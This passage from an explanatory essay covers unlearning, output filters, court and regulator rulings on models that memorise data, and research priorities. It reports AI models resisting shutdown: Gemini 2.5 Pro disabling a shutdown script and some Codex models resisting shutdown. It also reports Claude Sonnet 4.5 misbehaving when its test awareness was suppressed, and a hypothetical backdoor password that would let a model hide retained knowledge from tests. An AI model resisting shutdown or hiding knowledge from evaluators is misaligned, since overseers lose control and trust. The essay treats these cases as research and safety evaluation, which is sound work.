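The EDPB also warns that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. A regulator could reasonably count relearning as a known attack, which would make it much harder for a company to show that an approximate unlearning method had made its model anonymous. The EDPB tells regulators to look for training methods such as differential privacy, which VaultGemma used, but it doesn't treat any single measure as conclusive.

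Most models don't need to be anonymous to be lawful. A company can often use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's interests and rights don't outweigh. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can help a company pass this test. It also mentions techniques meant to remove or suppress personal data after training, and a way for people to report memorized data so the company can try to unlearn it. A filter can therefore help justify running a model that contains personal data, but it can't make that model anonymous.

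If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The regulator can also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Bogen and colleagues think erasing an entire model because one person asked would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17, since the model was also trained on thousands of other people's data. The case would be different if the company had no right to any of the data.

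### Song lyrics in the weights

Copyright law raises the similar question of whether a model that can recite a work contains a copy of it. Two European courts answered differently within a week of each other in November 2025.

In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT recited in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. According to the editors' headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court could establish that the model had memorized a text by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. It held that memorization was a reproduction under German copyright law because the work was physically fixed in the model and could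 be made perceptible indirectly. As datenrecht.ch reports, the court also held that the text and data mining exception doesn't cover such copies.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the generated images after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, so blocking was enough to end that part of the dispute. Getty still argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court disagreed, finding that the model's weights didn't store any of Getty's photographs and never had. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

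The courts disagreed partly because the facts differed. The Munich court saw lyrics that the model had reproduced, while the London judge found that the model stored none of the works at issue. An English court might take a different view of a model that had memorized a photograph, and a German court might find no copy in a model that couldn't reproduce the lyrics.

The Munich judgment isn't final. The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending. The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of the questions first. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case already before that court.

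### What a copy in the weights would require

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It acknowledged that a company can't easily take training data out of a finished model but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI may have to combine several measures, such as output filters now and licenses or retraining for later models. These would deal with the two parts of the order quite differently:

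| Measure | Lyrics shown to users | Copy in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Mostly stopped | Still there |
| Running the model only outside Germany | No change | Still there, but not on German servers |
| Unlearning the lyrics | Less likely | Possibly still recoverable |
| Retraining without the lyrics | Much less likely | Gone, if the company found every copy |
| License from GEMA | Allowed | Allowed |

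(These are inferences from the order and from research on unlearning, and no court has assessed them.)

Retraining without nine songs would be manageable, but the same reasoning would apply to every protected text the model had memorized, and OpenAI has no complete list of those. A license would make removal unnecessary. GEMA has said it wants license fees for both training and outputs, so the ruling is more likely to lead OpenAI to pay for the texts than to remove them from the model.

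The court's way of proving memorization also creates an odd incentive. If a model no longer recites a song in response to a simple prompt, a rights holder has much weaker evidence that the weights contain it. A good filter would weaken that evidence as much as unlearning would. The filter may also need its own record of the lyrics. Bogen and colleagues similarly point out that a filter has to recognize Spiderman to block him, so a company that removed him from its model might still have him elsewhere in its system.

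German copyright law also lets a rights holder demand the destruction of unlawful copies, unless that would be disproportionate. The provisions listed at the top of the GEMA v OpenAI judgment don't include that one, so the case is weak evidence that a court would order a company to destroy a model. The developer of an open-weight model would be in a worse position than OpenAI, because everyone who downloaded the model would receive the unlawful copy in it.

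The same Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth without GEMA's consent, including copying them in the United States to train a model. Each violation could cost up to €250,000. An output filter can't satisfy this part of the order because the copying happens before the model produces anything. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, the judgment was not yet final and Suno had admitted using "Forever Young" during development.

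### The music publishers' agreement with Anthropic

American courts have been more receptive to filters. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced them. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. In January 2025, a California judge approved an agreement between the two sides that settled part of that request. Anthropic promised to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to future models. If the publishers report a failure, the company has to investigate and respond.

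The agreement didn't require Anthropic to remove any lyrics from Claude. It also left the publishers free to argue that the training itself was unlawful, though in March 2025 the judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued. So the publishers accepted an output filter as a temporary solution, and the agreement didn't settle whether a filter would be enough in the end.

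Another California judge gave filters more legal weight in June 2025, in a case that book authors brought against Anthropic. The judge assumed that the models retained compressed copies of the books but still ruled that training the models was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. He noted that Anthropic's software kept infringing text from reaching users and that the authors hadn't claimed otherwise. His fair use ruling did not cover the pirated library that some of the books came from. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not the models.

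If other American judges follow this reasoning, a company won't necessarily have to change a model that has a copy in its weights, and the filter will be part of the company's defense. If they don't, they could order the destruction of infringing copies, which federal law allows. The New York Times has asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models.

### What the European safety code accepts

Safety rules mainly address the harm people could do by misusing a system, so the distinction between blocking and removal matters less for them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

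The code's safety chapter gives examples of suitable mitigations, including filtering training data, monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. Nearly every safeguard that companies describe in their system cards falls under one of these. Unlearning isn't named, but the list is open-ended and also mentions other emerging techniques, so a company could still propose unlearning.

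The code therefore accepts filters, but it requires mitigations to hold up well enough against deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks and further fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. A classifier can meet that standard for a model behind an API, but an open-weight model would need a safeguard that still works after release, such as filtered training data.

The code's copyright chapter takes a similar approach. Signatories promise to use proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material, and an output filter can be such a safeguard. But a company could keep that promise and still lose a case like GEMA's, because the code doesn't change copyright law.

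### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made the clearest demands for removal. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

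The FTC obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022. The company had collected data from children through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. It had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, and paid a $1.5 million penalty. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photos, and the models built with them, from a face recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

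The FTC wanted to stop these companies from keeping what they had gained by misusing people's data. Blocking the models' outputs would not have achieved this, because the companies would still have had the models. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court had to decide whether unlearning would have been enough.

These were specialized systems, much cheaper to replace than a large language model. The same order against a leading AI company could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, over data that made up a tiny part of its training set. A regulator might then be more willing to accept a replacement model built without the data. A company that had kept a complete record of its training could in principle produce exactly the model it would have had without the data. A company that used an approximate unlearning method would have to persuade the regulator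 that whatever remained of the data in the weights no longer mattered.

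## What should researchers work on, given this gap?

Companies use few of the unlearning and editing methods that researchers publish. It would make sense for researchers to work on something else if companies had tried these methods and found them useless, but a company may also ignore a method because it is too new or because it protects against something the company hasn't yet faced, such as the theft of its weights.

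### Low adoption as evidence

The time between publication and use varies widely. Activation probes date from 2016, and their documented use in Gemini and GPT-5.6 came about a decade later. Anyone who judged probes by their adoption in 2020 would have given up on a method that companies now use every day. By contrast, *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* notes that Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used emotion vectors, although the paper on them had come out only that April.

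How much a lack of adoption shows depends on whether the company needed the method. Suppose a new unlearning method has a 50% chance of working. A company with private weights has little use for it, so it might adopt a working method 5% of the time and a useless one 1% of the time. Learning that this company didn't adopt the method lowers the 50% only to 49%. An open-weight developer has much more to gain and might adopt a working method half the time. If that developer passes it up, the 50% falls to about 34%. (All these numbers are invented.)

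The lack of unlearning in gpt-oss and Apertus is therefore stronger evidence against unlearning than its absence from Claude. But both models came out in 2025, before the combinations of methods that held up best against retraining, so they are evidence against RMU and NPO but almost no evidence about the newer methods. Weight editing looks weak because edits often fail in realistic tests, which is a problem whether or not any company wants to use them.

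### Removing knowledge from the weights

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger (2024) makes the most ambitious argument for continuing work on unlearning. Roger repeats the familiar concern that a new jailbreak can extract whatever a model still knows, and adds that a capable model with goals its developers didn't intend could use its knowledge against them. A filter on users' requests does little about that second risk.

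Roger would remove knowledge of virology and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it. He would also remove known software vulnerabilities, persuasion strategies and descriptions of how an AI might gain power, except from models used to defend against these things. Planning an attack is much harder without such knowledge. Adding false knowledge might also work. If 90% of the vulnerabilities a model knew were fake and it couldn't tell which, it would pick three real ones in a row about once in a thousand tries (0.1³), and each failure could expose it. But the simplest version of this idea failed in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

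Roger accepts that removal can't stop a model from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. Removal also can't stop a model from working out the missing information or reading it in a prompt. He expects this second problem to grow as models improve, and doesn't think removal would contain a radically superintelligent model.

Roger's approach is attractive partly because researchers can measure success. In the relearning test he developed with Deeb, retraining pushes the model to answer, so it should expose knowledge the model was merely withholding. One weakness, raised in the discussion under his post, is that a method could make a model very hard to retrain while leaving the knowledge accessible through a secret password. The model would then pass the test even though the knowledge was still there. This possibility matters more now that a few methods do well on the test than it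 did when they all failed.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) are much more doubtful about removing dangerous abilities. They argue that such abilities often come from combining harmless pieces of knowledge, so a model could rebuild them after removal. Removal could also make a model less safe, because a model that knows nothing about security flaws may fail to notice them in the code it writes. They recommend using unlearning to delete specific data and looking for other ways to control capabilities.

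Roger also thinks facts are easier to remove than the ability to reason with them, but he believes many skills depend on removable information, as writing Python depends on knowing its syntax. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a dangerous skill consists of facts that a model couldn't infer. That share is probably large for virology protocols and smaller for hacking, where a good programmer can find new flaws.

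Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a deletion request identifies particular data. But requests keep arriving, and damage accumulates. Ren and colleagues give the example of a method that costs a model 3% of its usefulness each time. After 20 rounds the loss is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that current methods aren't ready to handle a sequence of unlearning requests. A company could instead start from the original model each time and unlearn all the requests together. It would also have to check the requests, since someone could submit poisoned text to damage the model.

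### Choosing what to forget

Some of the failures may come from using a method for the wrong goal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals. Untraining should produce a model like one trained without the specific examples an engineer supplies, while unlearning should produce a model like one trained without any of the training data's examples of the unwanted subject.

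Suppose the training data contains 10,000 virology papers and an engineer supplies 200 of them. Perfect untraining gives a model that has learned from the other 9,800, which probably knows nearly as much virology as before. A standard measure of how much a model depends on a single example i is

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on i, trained without i].

If those probabilities are 90% and 88%, the score is 0.02, and there is almost nothing to untrain. Removing the model's knowledge of the subject would still require a large change.

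Triantafillou and colleagues cite research on corrupted training data in which methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically when researchers had found only some of the bad examples. A company trying to remove a dangerous subject will nearly always have only some of the relevant examples. Researchers still don't know how many examples a company needs or which methods generalize best from a few, and a university group could study both questions on small models.

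Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". Both groups want researchers to say which model they are trying to match, which would help regardless of the terms they use. Neither definition covers very general abilities, because no identifiable part of the training data produces them.

### Moving the work into training

Data filtering and selective gradient masking held up better against retraining than the older unlearning methods. That is a good reason to put more effort into controlling what a model learns in the first place. Roger lists filtering among his hopes and suggests a variation, in which a company trains a base model without specialized knowledge and then adds only the subjects it wants. Goodfire's *Intentional design* argues more broadly for using interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, to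 steer training. Goodfire is developing technology for this, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

Researchers can study training without pretraining an enormous model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang on fine-tuning data in which every example contained a misleading cue, so a filter would have had to discard all of it. Casademunt and Juang instead identified the directions in the model's activations that represented unwanted concepts and blocked them during training. They used this method to prevent emergent misalignment without changing the data. A university could do such work on an open-weight model.

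Roger also gives the best reason for caution about filtering. A company has to get it right on the first try, because experiments on small models don't reliably predict what a large one can guess. For an open-weight developer planning its next model, filtering still looks like the best option, because the alternative is a repair that others can spend as long as they like trying to undo.

### Testing under production conditions

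Nanda and colleagues changed their research after disappointing results. They spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations more accurately. The measurements improved, but it was unclear what the improvement was good for. They learned much more when they turned to practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but this was mostly false. The features also did poorly at unlearning.

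They now advise choosing a task that would show real progress, trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing, and inventing something more complicated only if those fail. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misaligned behavior. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

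For unlearning and editing, this advice means starting with a good prompt and a good classifier, and testing on long documents and realistic traffic. Kramár and colleagues did this with Gemini's probes. They tested on kinds of data that differed from the training data, and they penalized false alarms on ordinary harmless requests most heavily. Techniques meant for production should also be simple. Nanda and colleagues warn that "if your thing is too complicated, no one will use it."

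Critics think this approach will miss important discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of a theory before inventing it. Another replied that most progress is incremental. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that comparisons with simple baselines select methods that beat the baseline rather than methods that improve understanding. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

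This advice is harder to apply to removal. As long as the company keeps its weights, a classifier will usually be cheaper and more convenient, so removal would fail a test limited to normal operation. Production conditions should also include the case where someone publishes the weights.

### Finding the cause first

OpenAI couldn't have removed the reward behind the goblins without first finding it, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair. Nanda and colleagues studied a case where Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal. A message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they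 added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Unlearning would have been an odd way to fix that. In the goblin, sycophancy and blackmail cases too, the companies looked for causes mainly by comparing outputs, rewards and training data, without a detailed account of how the network worked internally.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues that harder cases will need such an account. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. The essay compares studying a model's behavior to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's full state, so it can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao reports progress toward such a full view of models. A well-known 2022 analysis needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behavior,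 while Gao's group explained behaviors of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

The group got those results from models it had trained to be easy to understand. A commenter also objected that no one could keep track of all the detail in a large model, or be sure that nothing relevant was hidden elsewhere in it. Gao's approach may become useful if models learn to conceal their reasons. For the annoying or embarrassing behaviors that companies have described so far, methods that take less work were enough, provided the investigator had access to the training records.

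### What companies could disclose

Outsiders usually don't have that access. After the Gemini investigation, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues could only speculate why, because the models were closed.

More disclosure would also help researchers choose problems. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* says its author had begun to think that only a handful of companies and governments could still make a difference, but was persuaded otherwise by the system card for Claude Mythos, which showed that Anthropic was using very recent techniques. A list of failures would be even more useful. If a company has tried unlearning on a large model, it could report which method it used and what broke. When companies announce that a classifier blocks fewer harmless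 requests, they could also publish how many harmful ones it misses.

Because attackers also read system cards, companies have good reason to keep a classifier's threshold and training examples private, but this is a weak reason to withhold a failed experiment on a retired model. A bigger obstacle is that companies gain little from publishing their failures. They might agree more readily to a joint test with researchers if both sides settled the terms of publication before anyone knew the result.

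### An evaluation both sides could accept

*Unlearning Imperative* (2025) found no widely accepted standard for measuring or verifying unlearning in language models, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls the inability to certify removal a fundamental barrier to using unlearning for security. Researchers could start with *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which provides shared software for running methods, benchmarks and stress tests. A company would need to add real user traffic and a strong classifier.

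Nobody has run the experiment proposed here. The company supplies an older model that it no longer sells. The company and the researchers choose a harmless specialist subject, such as the chemistry of textile dyes, so that they can publish everything about the attacks. They then compare the unprotected model with five alternatives: a system prompt, a production-quality classifier, refusal training, the best available unlearning method, and unlearning combined with the classifier.

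| Measurement | Test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | One million real requests, including long documents | Company |
| Harmless answers made worse | Blind comparison of 10,000 pairs of answers, many on general chemistry | Both |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Equal paid hours for the same testers on each version | Both |
| Recovery by retraining | 10 to 10,000 steps, with several training methods | Academics |
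| Survival of routine changes | Quantization and ordinary fine-tuning | Academics |
| Repeated requests | Twenty deletions, one after another | Academics |
| Cost | Computing for setup and for each request | Company |

The company needs the million requests because good classifiers have such low false-positive rates. At a rate of 0.05%, it would expect to wrongly block about 500 requests, give or take 44, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.05% from 0.06%. Judging whether answers have become worse takes much more work, so this measurement would be less precise. With 10,000 pairs, the reviewers could detect damage to one answer in 100 but not to one in 2,000.

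Jailbreaks have the opposite problem, since testers may need a thousand hours to find even one that gets past a good classifier. To see whether unlearning adds anything, the testers should also attack the unlearned model with the classifier switched off. The chance that an attack succeeds is roughly

Pr(success) = Pr(passes classifier) × Pr(model answers, once past it).

If the unprotected model answers 90% of such requests correctly and the unlearned model answers 18%, unlearning cuts the overall risk to a fifth of what it was, assuming attacks get past the classifier equally often in both cases.

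For retraining, the academics would use separate facts for training and testing, as Deeb and Roger did, but correct the score for guessing:

recovery = (a_u − g) / (a_o − g).

Here a_u is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, a_o is the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, and g is the score from guessing. If a_u is 53%, a_o is 60% and g is 25%, recovery is 80%, whereas dividing 53 by 60 would give 88%. The academics should also apply the unlearning method themselves, from published code, to rule out a hidden password.

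The company and the academics would have to agree on the passing criteria in advance. They might require that recovery stay below 20% after 10,000 steps and that no more than one in 100 harmless answers get noticeably worse. The company's user data would never leave its servers, and the academics could publish the results whatever they were.

Dye chemistry may be easier to remove than virology, because virology is more closely connected to useful medicine. The company could repeat the tests privately on biology and publish only the scores. An outside body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could check them.
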